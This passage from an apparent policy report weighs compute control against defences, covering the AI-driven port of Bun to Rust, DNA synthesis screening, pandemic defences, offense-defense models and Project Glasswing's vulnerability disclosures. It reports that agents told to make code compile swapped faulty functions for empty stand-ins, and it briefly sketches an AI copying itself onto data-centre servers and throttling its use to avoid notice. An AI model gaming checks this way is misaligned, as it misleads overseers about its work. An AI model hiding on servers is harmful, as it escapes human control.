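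A mathematical proof that the old and new programs are equivalent would cover every input. ForCLift, a DARPA-backed project described in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025), aims to make formal verification of translated code possible. But full equivalence is the wrong goal, because a perfect copy would keep any buffer overflows in the original. Engineers first have to decide which of the old program's behaviour was intended, and old libraries often have no document that settles this.

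Rust programmers can also run their tests under Miri, a tool that reports undefined behaviour. According to the Rust project's documentation, Miri checks only particular executions, as other tests do, so it can't show that code is sound. Code is sound if no safe code can ever trigger undefined behaviour through it.

Review and deployment follow testing. IFP believes human review time has replaced translation time as the main bottleneck. Deployment depends on people outside the project, who may have no reason to replace a library that seems to work.

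### The Bun port

Bun is the clearest example of how far AI had pushed these limits by 2026. It runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to convert all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days in May. For comparison, daily.dev, summarising an IEEE Spectrum article, put the limit of reliable AI translation at about 5,000 lines with human oversight.

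Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in 2025, so he has an interest in the port's success. He describes the method in enough detail to judge it:

1. He spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to converting Zig patterns into Rust. Copies of Claude then worked out how long the data in each field of the program's structures had to last.
2. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies translated all 1,448. For each copy that wrote code, two others looked for faults. They saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning.
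3. The first complete version didn't compile. The copies worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, one package at a time.
4. They then ran Bun's existing tests and repaired the failures. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.
5. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all platforms. On Linux alone there were 60,624 tests.

The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks that doing it by hand would have taken three engineers a year, and that the team would never have attempted it.

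He also had to stop the agents from cheating. When he told them to make the code compile, some replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He then instructed the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke afterwards, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion (a check that something is true), while Rust leaves debug assertions, and any code inside them, out of the finished product. One such assertion also updated a list of files, so a feature worked for Bun's developers but failed for its users.

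Another regression, similar to the nine-character name, came from a placeholder number that the port left in the code that stores file names. The placeholder exposed an old bug that wrote one place past the end of a list. Bun's Zig version for macOS and Linux had no length check there, but the Rust version stopped instead of writing past the end.

Outsiders found a more serious problem within days of the merge. Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite* describes a function that could return a reference to text after the program had released the memory that held it. The compiler did not catch this because the code was in an unsafe block inside the function, so other programmers could cause a use-after-free without writing any unsafe code themselves. The proposed fix marked the function as unsafe, which warns callers but leaves them to avoid the error, according to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). By July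 about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in unsafe blocks, about the same share as in Android. Most of these blocks were single lines that call C or C++ libraries.

The first stable Rust version of Bun came out on 20 August with many new features, according to Sumner and colleagues' *Bun 1.4* (2026). Two weeks later, Sumner's release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed fixes for 202 issues. The notes describe at least five of these as regressions in version 1.4.0, though the new features, rather than the rewrite, may have caused some of them. Two other fixes concerned add-ons written in other languages, which could still make Bun use memory it had released or release memory still in use.

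*My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) makes the best argument against trusting the port. Kelley, who leads the Zig project, asks why tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of AI-written Rust that people hadn't reviewed. Sumner read much of the code, but no person read all of it. The regressions support Kelley's argument about untested behaviour.

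For memory errors, though, Bun has the compiler to check the code as well as the tests. According to Bun's rewrite plan, quoted in *TWiR quote of the week*, 75 of the past bugs examined would not have compiled under Rust's rules. Prisma, a separate company that runs customers' programs on Bun, also reports that the memory leaks and recovery failures it had seen in the old version were gone. The port probably made Bun safer against memory attacks while adding a smaller number of ordinary faults.

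Few old C libraries have the advantages Bun had. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without changes. Its developers knew the code, wanted the change and could release it themselves. A library with two volunteer maintainers may have few tests and nobody who knows Rust.

Programs that move to Rust piece by piece also keep a boundary with their remaining C code. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) reports an AI audit of this boundary in 16 widely used Rust packages. The audit found 284 defects, 225 of them undefined behaviour, and another 15 in the Linux kernel's Rust code. Almost none of the agents' reports were false, so such audits could be a low-effort last step in a translation. But repeated audits found more defects than any single one, so one clean audit doesn't show that the boundary is safe.

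### The Great Refactor

IFP wants to use AI to translate the open-source libraries that thousands of companies depend on. A new non-profit with tens of staff would convert 100 million lines of code to Rust before 2030, for about $100 million over five years. The US government would provide $50–75 million of this, and technology companies would provide much of the rest. The non-profit would start with software that handles data from untrusted sources, such as file parsers and network protocols, and would help maintainers adopt the translated code.

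The cost of porting Bun suggests that the budget is reasonable. Computing for the port cost about 31 cents a line. At that rate, 100 million lines would cost $31 million, which leaves more than two-thirds of the money for people. The target equals about 187 programs of Bun's size, which ten teams working at Sumner's pace would port in seven months.

Review would take much longer. If an engineer can check 200 lines an hour, 100 million lines would take 500,000 hours. Thirty engineers each reviewing code for 1,500 hours a year would need about 11 years. The plan therefore works only if AI does most of the checking and people concentrate on unsafe blocks and disputed behaviour. IFP proposes a similar approach, with automated equivalence checks and experts as a final layer. It concedes that even extensive tests may not establish that a translation matches the original.

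IFP expects savings of about $2 billion. It assumes that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors, that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, and that attackers exploit 0.5% of them, with each exploit costing $4.8 million on average. Each memory error therefore costs an average of $27,000, so the savings reach $2 billion only if the code has about one vulnerability per thousand lines. Well-tested libraries probably have fewer, which would reduce the savings in proportion. A tenth of the estimated savings would still be twice the programme's cost.

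The timeline is the weakest part of IFP's plan. The plan, published in August 2025, allows three to five years for the work, but according to daily.dev the organisers still had to secure the money. If work began in early 2027, it would end between 2030 and 2032. Better models could speed up the translation, but they would do less to speed up adoption of the new libraries by maintainers and companies.

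### How long the defence takes

The lead time D runs until enough of the vulnerable machines are using the new software. A product that updates itself can reach that point soon after release. Bun took three and a half months from the first day of the port to a stable version. For a factory controller, translation is a small part of the lead time.

Safety-critical equipment often needs new certification when its software changes, and many owners replace a device only when it wears out. Suppose that translation takes T years and certification C years, and that owners then replace their devices at a steady rate over a service life of L years. The time until a share s of the devices run the new software is

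D = T + C + s·L.

If translation takes one year, certification takes two and devices last 15 years, half the devices are safe after 10.5 years and 90% after 16.5. These inputs are assumptions, and certification time and service life vary a lot between industries. If devices can be updated in place, service life adds little delay and D falls to about three years, but some old processors can't run Rust programs.

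| Software | Translation and testing | Certification, adoption or replacement | Rough lead time D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product with good tests, its own engineers and automatic updates | 3 months to 1 year | Weeks to months | 4 months to 2 years |
| 100 million lines of open-source libraries | 3 to 5 years from funding | 1 to 2 years more | 4 to 7 years |
| Industrial devices that accept updates | About 1 year | About 2 years | About 3 years |
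| Industrial devices that owners must replace | About 1 year | 9.5 years for half, 15.5 for 90% | 10 to 17 years |

The first row starts from Bun's time, and its upper end allows for weaker tests. The adoption time for libraries is also an assumption.

Bun's stable release came about four and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and shortly before an open-weight model could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Sumner wanted fewer crashes and wasn't trying to finish before that model came out, but the dates show that a well-prepared team can finish a rewrite in under five months. He also had a frontier model that most maintainers could not yet use.

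For everything below the first row, the window for that capability closed long before a rewrite could have been ready. A tenfold cut in compute might lengthen a future window by a year or two. That would be enough time for many more self-updating products, and for the most exposed parsers and network libraries if their maintainers began at once. It would make almost no difference to devices that are replaced only after 15 years. Their owners need protection that doesn't depend on new software inside the device, such as keeping the device off the internet.

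### Attacks that don't need a memory error

The 70% figure describes vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, so it overstates how many attacks a rewrite would stop. In 2021 attackers broke into systems around the world through Log4j, a library for recording events written in Java, which is already memory-safe. The attacks worked because Log4j was designed to follow instructions embedded in the text it recorded.

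Version 1.4.1 of Bun fixed a similar mistake, which memory-safety rules don't prevent. When Bun made a secure connection, it could check the server's certificate against a name supplied in the request instead of the one in the web address. Many programs that relay traffic take that name from a user, so the user could influence which server Bun trusted.

Attackers don't need a flaw in the program if they have an employee's password or find a database left open to the internet. IFP expects them to turn to such methods, especially tricking people, as memory errors become rarer. A hospital would still need to limit what each account can do and keep backups that an intruder can't reach, and it can start on both before its software is rewritten.

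## Biodefence milestones that would make compute control less necessary

Compute control offers less protection against engineered disease than against hacking, because many universities can afford to train the AI models that work directly with DNA and proteins, and because part of the danger comes from progress in biotechnology that needs no AI.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. The training compute that Epoch AI could find or estimate ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. The largest biology-specific runs used about a hundredth of the compute of frontier AI training, and 1,000 Nvidia H100s at 40% of full speed could complete one in a month. The gap shows no clear sign of closing. In an older and smaller Epoch AI dataset, the training compute of leading protein language models grew about 3.7-fold a year, versus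 about fivefold for the largest AI models of any kind.

Universities build most biological models, so a compute limit low enough to cover them would mainly restrict academic research. It might not slow progress much, because compute may not be the main constraint. Epoch AI thinks a lack of good data holds the field back more. Controls on newly created data about dangerous pathogens might therefore achieve more than controls on chips. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that rules designed for chatbots, such as reporting requirements for models trained with very large amounts of compute, may have little effect on biological tools.

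### What a language model adds for a novice

General language models pose a different danger, because they could teach laboratory skills to people who lack them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models, without safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without a teacher on five tasks modelled on producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in.

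Four people with language models (5.2% of the group) completed the core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and its members usually got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

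The trial is stronger evidence that laboratory work is hard than that language models don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment.

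Later models could help novices more. Christine Wormuth, who heads the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, writes that AI now outperforms many PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory skills. The mid-2025 models also did well on such questions, but they gave novices little measurable help. Hong and colleagues expect models to help more when they are specialised in biology, when users have more practice, and when software connects the models to automated laboratories. Their tasks did not include buying materials or setting up a laboratory, so even a large improvement on those tasks would not show that a novice could do the whole job.

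Compute control can delay the training of a more helpful language model, but open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. It can't delay risks that don't depend on AI. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, proposes three layers of protection against deliberate pandemics. Esvelt expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to cause a pandemic single-handedly. His forecast concerned access to biotechnology in general, so governments would need these defences even if nobody released another AI model.

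### Delay: screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers order DNA from companies that make it to a given sequence. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they check the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Companies that skip these checks save money and can win orders from those that don't. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack describes screening from a DNA company's point of view and asks Congress to make it compulsory.

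IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) considers synthetic DNA the best place to intervene, after its authors and their research partners compared it with more than 200 alternatives. An order for DNA shows who the buyer is and what they want to make, whereas an order for pipettes shows only who the buyer is. Nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

IFP proposes two targets for 2030. More than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. IFP also wants screening to stay cheap and quick for legitimate customers.

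Estimates of current screening coverage depend on what is counted. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, an older report, estimates that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who screen voluntarily, make up roughly 80% of the industry. But *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025) reports that the consortium had only 40 members in 2025, while IFP counts about 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. The 80% figure probably measures sales or capacity, so it doesn't mean the industry has already met the 2030 target.

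According to IFP's model, screening gives little protection until 50% to 60% of companies do it, and then its value rises quickly. Part of the benefit comes from deterrence, since an attacker can't be sure which companies will report an order. The model depends on assumptions about how attackers behave, which nobody can check without known cases.

US rules changed on 5 November 2026. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and an institution that breaks it can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy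 covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Two bills before Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. One would direct the Commerce Department to require it of all gene synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The European Commission proposed its own safeguards in December 2025 as part of the Biotech Act, but Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reported in mid-2026 that full negotiations had not begun.

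The United States has 25% of gene-length providers, China 33% and the European Union 11%. Even if all three passed mandates and every company complied, coverage would reach only 69%, so meeting the target would also require action by other countries or voluntary screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the American market could persuade foreign companies to screen. IFP found a German provider that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

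AI can also make screening less reliable, because a program that looks for known sequences may not recognise a protein that AI has redesigned. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this with four DNA companies in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on a computer, and that the companies' software missed thousands. After an update, the software caught 97% of the most dangerous ones, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. The variants were only predictions, so it's unclear how many would have worked.

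The quick repair is encouraging, but it covers only one method of redesign. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, restate the 2030 targets on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on DNA security. They concede that screening may become less robust than they had hoped and say they would then move effort elsewhere. A pass on the 90% test in 2028 would therefore be weak evidence that screening will still work in 2030, so regulators should repeat the test every year with current AI design tools.

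### Detect: sequencing everything in a sample

Most disease surveillance looks for pathogens on a list. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it can also find a virus that nobody was looking for. Technicians collect wastewater or nasal swabs, extract the genetic material and read many fragments of it. Software then looks for fragments that resemble dangerous viruses, and for any sequence that becomes steadily more common from week to week, as a spreading virus would.

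Most fragments in wastewater come from bacteria, so finding a rare virus requires a lot of sequencing. If one fragment in 100 million came from the virus (an invented figure), a billion fragments would contain about ten from it. Sequencing ten times as many fragments would find a virus at roughly a tenth of the concentration. If infections double every three days, that brings the warning forward by

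3 × log₂(10) ≈ 10 days.

If infections double only once a month, the same improvement gains about 100 days. Metagenomics is therefore most valuable against slow epidemics such as HIV, which spread for decades before doctors first described AIDS in 1981. Against a fast respiratory virus, doctors may notice unusual illness almost as soon as sequencing detects the virus.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has collected swabs from volunteers at airports since 2021 and samples aircraft wastewater, mostly to track variants of known viruses. SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, lists its studies of wastewater sequencing, indoor air sampling and different sampling strategies in *Find out more*. These programmes are still far from a network that would reliably detect an unknown virus.

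A reasonable milestone for 2030 would be weekly metagenomic sequencing in the largest cities and at the busiest international airports, with results within seven days. Health agencies could test this network by adding a harmless genetic marker to samples without telling the analysts. The network would pass if it detected the marker at the concentration expected when one person in 1,000 is infected.

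### Defend: stockpiled respirators

The third layer has to work against a virus for which no vaccine exists. Jeremy's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum describes Esvelt's goal as eliminating the virus while maintaining food, water, power, policing and health care. The people who provide these services can't stay at home, so they need protection on the first day.

An N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of the particles that are hardest to catch, but air leaks in around the edges. US workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted N95 or reusable rubber half-mask cuts the wearer's exposure to airborne particles tenfold. The half-masks last for years if the wearer changes the filters. Respirators work against almost any airborne pathogen, including new ones.

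When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95s, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Reusable masks make this gap manageable. A country with 50 million essential workers would need 9 billion disposable respirators to give each worker one a day for six months, but only 50 million reusable masks. At an assumed $40 per mask with spare filters, the reusable stockpile would cost $2 billion.

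A large country could set a milestone of having a reusable respirator and six months of filters for every essential worker by the end of 2029. Auditors can count respirators in warehouses, but they should also run drills to find out how many workers receive a well-fitting one within a week.

### Defend: cleaner indoor air

Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light all reduce the amount of live virus in a room. Engineers compare them by equivalent air changes per hour, written λ below. If infected people release virus at a rate G into a room of volume V, and the air mixes well, the concentration settles at

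C = G/(λV).

Raising λ from 2 to 10 therefore cuts the concentration by 80%. People standing close together benefit less, because they breathe each other's air before it mixes with the rest of the air.

Conventional germicidal lamps can injure eyes and skin, so installers put them inside ducts or above head height. Far-UVC lamps emit a shorter wavelength, about 222 nanometres, which damages viruses and bacteria but barely penetrates living skin or the surface of the eye. They can therefore shine on the air people are breathing. In 2022 British researchers tested five far-UVC lamps in a room-sized chamber, and the lamps cut the steady level of an airborne bacterium by about 98%. The lamps may not perform as well in an occupied classroom, which has furniture, shadows and people who move about.

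Far-UVC lamps are on sale, but few are in use. International bodies disagree about how much exposure is safe over a working day, and the lamps produce some ozone, which ventilation has to remove. Filters and better ventilation don't have these problems, although they can be noisy or expensive to run.

A demanding but achievable milestone would be for hospitals, care homes, schools and major stations to be able to reach ten equivalent air changes per hour on an outbreak setting by 2032. Inspectors could measure this with a harmless test aerosol. The equipment would also reduce ordinary flu and colds, which gives owners a reason to pay for it before any emergency.

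### Defend: vaccines within 100 days

The 100 Days Mission, which Britain proposed to the G7 in 2021, aims to have safe and effective vaccines, tests and treatments available within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine to complete large trials received authorisation in Britain 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence.

Designing the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 took days, and the first volunteer in an American trial received a dose 65 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Most of the remaining time went on trials and production. To shorten these stages, developers need to test prototype vaccines for each major family of viruses in advance, so that only the component specific to the new virus has to change in an emergency. Regulators also need to agree beforehand what evidence they will accept, and manufacturers need to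 keep capacity ready.

Esvelt doubts that 100 days would be soon enough. He told 80,000 Hours that the Omicron variant infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its first sequencing. If infections doubled every three days, 100 days would allow 33 doublings, enough to get from one case to everyone on Earth. If other measures stretched the doubling time to two weeks, infections would grow only about 140-fold over the same 100 days.

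Vaccines also have to be manufactured and distributed after they are authorised. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage against COVID-19, even though that rollout was the fastest in history. A milestone for 2030 should therefore cover the supply of doses as well as authorisation. Developers could choose a virus family with no licensed vaccine, rehearse every step from genetic sequence to authorisation decision in 100 days, and show that factories could supply all essential workers within another 100 days.

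### Bringing a reproduction number of 3 below 1

The reproduction number R is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. If several measures each prevent a share e of infections and work independently, then

R = R₀ × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × …

where R₀ is the number without any measures. In the invented example below, R₀ is 3, so the measures together have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections.

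| Measure added | Share of infections prevented | R afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.00 |
| Cleaner air prevents 80% of infections in buildings where 30% of them occur | 24% | 2.28 |
| People wear respirators in half of risky encounters, which prevents 80% of those infections | 40% | 1.37 |
| Early detection allows testing and isolation | 30% | 0.96 |
| Half the population receives a vaccine that prevents 90% of transmission | 45% | 0.53 |

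The first three measures together bring R just below 1, though no single measure comes close on its own. Without the cleaner air R would be 1.26, and without respirators it would be 1.60. Once half the population has the vaccine, people could stop wearing respirators and R would still be about 0.88.

An R of 0.96 leaves almost no margin. If each round of infection takes five days, cases would take about 80 days to halve. At an R of 0.53, they would halve in less than six days.

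The multiplication also assumes that every measure works equally well everywhere. Suppose 40% of infections happen at home, where nobody wears a respirator or has clean-air equipment. Those infections alone give an R of 1.2, so nothing done in public buildings could stop the epidemic. Testing would have to find infected people early enough for them to isolate from their families, or households would need their own masks and air filters.

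### Where money, factories and regulators set the pace

AI already makes some of this work cheaper. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks on customers ordering DNA cost $1.18 each, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, with similar or better accuracy. AI can also search metagenomic data and propose vaccine designs. But other tasks take most of the time in each layer. The lead times below are rough judgements, counted from the decision to fund the work.

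| Milestone | Lead time | What limits it most | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening at 80% of companies | 3 to 5 years | Regulation in several countries | Customer checks and software updates |
| Metagenomic network | 2 to 4 years | Money for sampling and sequencing | Analysis of the data |
| Respirators for essential workers | 1 to 3 years | Money, then manufacturing | Almost nothing |
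| Cleaner air in public buildings | 5 to 10 years | Money for building work, and for far-UVC also exposure rules and lamp production | Lamp design |
| Vaccines within 100 days | 4 to 8 years | Trials, regulation and reserve factories | Vaccine design |

Some of these delays have little to do with computing power, as screening shows. The White House issued its new policy 15 months after the deadline in the president's order. According to Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, NIST's duties under the policy depend on funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money will come in time. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

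Biology also limits how fast vaccine trials can run. The first COVID-19 vaccine needed two doses three weeks apart, and its trial began counting protection a week after the second. That schedule would use 28 of the 100 days, however well the vaccine was designed. Regulators assessing far-UVC light similarly need to see what years of exposure do to people's eyes and skin.

Only the respirator stockpile could plausibly be decided on and completed within the extra year or two that a tenfold cut in compute might provide. Toner dates the warning to 2025, so the slower defences are already late for models that help novices with known pathogens. A government that can't do everything at once should buy the respirators first.

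Other biodefence work is worth doing before there is better evidence about AI. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom Wang also quotes, wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness because they help against any pandemic, natural or deliberate. IFP cites an estimate that compulsory DNA screening alone would return £3.50 for every pound spent in Britain.

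## Whether defenders can rely on having more compute

Some supporters of compute control think it will still be useful after it stops keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers. AI developers, cloud companies and governments will still own most of the world's chips, so they should discover each new danger first and be able to use far more compute for defence than criminals can for attack. If so, defenders wouldn't have to finish all their work before attackers gain these capabilities, because they could keep up afterwards.

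### From larger training runs to defender systems

The idea that defenders can rely on having more compute is based on the performance effect, which keeps the largest developers' models ahead. Pilz and colleagues suggest using those models to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They make an exception for fields such as biotechnology, where attackers may have such a large advantage that even a much better model wouldn't protect people.

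In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Rob Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" that watch the internet and stop attacks as they begin. Heim thought these might work, but that defence might also stay more manual. He added that owning the hardware helps defenders too, because data centres run close to full capacity, so an AI that copied itself onto their servers would displace customers' computing jobs and somebody would notice. It could hide by using less of each server, as some cryptocurrency-mining malware does, but then it would get less done.

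AI companies have since adopted a simpler approach, giving selected defenders early access to the best models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. In September, OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers and released a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

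### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growth in investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. When both armies are small, the defender can't guard a long border, so adding soldiers to both sides helps the invader get through the gaps until the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border.

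The same thing can happen with software flaws. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and a side that spends effort x finds any given one with probability 1 − e^(−x). The attacker can use a flaw that it has found and the defender has not, which has probability

q = (1 − e^(−a)) × e^(−d),

where a is the attacker's effort and d the defender's. The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − q)^20.

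| Attacker's effort | Attacker's chance if the defender spends the same | Attacker's chance if the defender spends three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 77% |
| 0.7 | Over 99% | 72% |
| 2 | 92% | 4% |
| 5 | 13% | Under 0.01% |

When both sides search very little, tripling the defender's effort hardly helps, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. At an effort of 2, tripling it helps a great deal. More compute therefore protects defenders only if they search thoroughly, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that many companies may not invest in defence at all.

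The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but stronger models find flaws that weaker ones miss. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In October, Anthropic reported that an unreleased model had combined four flaws in Chrome to get past several layers of the browser's protection. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* notes that nobody has independently repeated the tests. If the results hold up, even the programs searched most heavily for flaws contain serious ones, and whoever gets the next model first has an advantage in finding them.

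### New code brings new flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on defenders being able to find every flaw, but developers keep adding flaws as they write new code. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models each flaw as a race between attackers and defenders to find it. If attackers find flaws at an average rate r and defenders at a rate m, attackers find a given flaw first with probability r/(r + m). Doubling both rates leaves this probability unchanged. If defenders search three times as fast as attackers and developers add 20 flaws a year, attackers find five of those flaws first, on average.

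Defenders do much better if they can search before attackers start. With a head start of h years, the attackers' chance falls to

e^(−mh) × r/(r + m).

Suppose defenders take a month on average to find a flaw (m = 12), attackers take three months (r = 4), and defenders have a three-month head start. Attackers then get about one new flaw every four years, instead of the five a year they would get if defenders had no head start. If both sides double their spending, attackers get about one every 80 years.

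Developers can create this head start by testing code before they release it. For old code, defenders need to have a strong model before attackers do. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, and a compute control that lengthens this lag gives defenders more time to search for flaws.

### What it costs to search a shared library

A hypothetical library has 500 modules and 20 flaws. A model can search one module for $20, and each search has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw there. An attacker who searches 50 modules spends $1,000 and finds one flaw on average.

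The defender has to search all 500 modules, and each round of searching costs $10,000 and finds only half the remaining flaws. After eight rounds, for a total of $80,000, an average of 0.08 flaws remain. The defender has spent 80 times as much as the attacker, but if 10,000 organisations use the library, the search costs each of them only $8. The attacker's average cost per flaw has risen from $1,000 to $256,000.

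In the Stackelberg model, the defender commits its spending before the attacker decides how hard to search. The defender's work on the library would deter an attacker who expects to make $100,000 from a flaw and would otherwise have searched for one, but it would not deter an attacker who expects $1 million. A hospital that runs its own custom software would have to pay the whole $80,000 for similar protection.

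The example favours the defender because it treats each round as independent, but a model that misses a flaw once may well miss it again. It also leaves out the work of checking and fixing what the model finds.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

DARPA tested both finding and fixing flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams' systems had to find and patch them without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of those. Each task cost about $152 on average. The result shows that AI can write many of the patches, but no outside maintainer in the competition had to review a patch and agree to release it.

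Project Glasswing relied on maintainers to patch the flaws it found. Within a month, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that only 33 organisations accounted for the partners' total, and that just over 9,300 patches had been released by October. If each patch fixed one flaw, they fixed about 7% of the total.

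Anthropic publishes more detail about the open-source work. The figures below for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, where Anthropic keeps a running count. The May figures are from Coopersmith (2026) and the November figures are from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
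| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6% of those reported) | 629 (12%) |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one rose from about 1,500 to 4,458. At the average pace between those two dates, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent them no more reports. Some reports will never need a patch, because they are false alarms, duplicates or bugs too minor to fix.

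Anthropic said in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. That average covers only patched bugs, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck doubts even the November count. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he reports that Anthropic's list of individual findings marks only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September, while the dashboard's figure rose from 421 to 629 over about the same two months. Garrity and Anthropic also disagree about the quality of the findings. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic service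 that sends findings without human review. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (September 2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as serious, whereas maintainers rated 51.3% of the same findings as serious.

Security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that outsiders couldn't check the data. Anthropic has since published more, but the two counts of fixes still don't match. By either count, finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them, so extra compute for searching would mostly add to the flaws waiting to be fixed.

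Companies can often fix their own code faster than open-source projects can fix theirs. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using another Anthropic tool with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to customers working on their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

### When users don't install the patch

A patch protects only the computers that install it, and it also shows attackers where the flaw was. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that AI now helps attackers work backwards from a patch to an exploit. A thorough search for flaws by a library's developers can therefore leave users who don't install the patches worse off.

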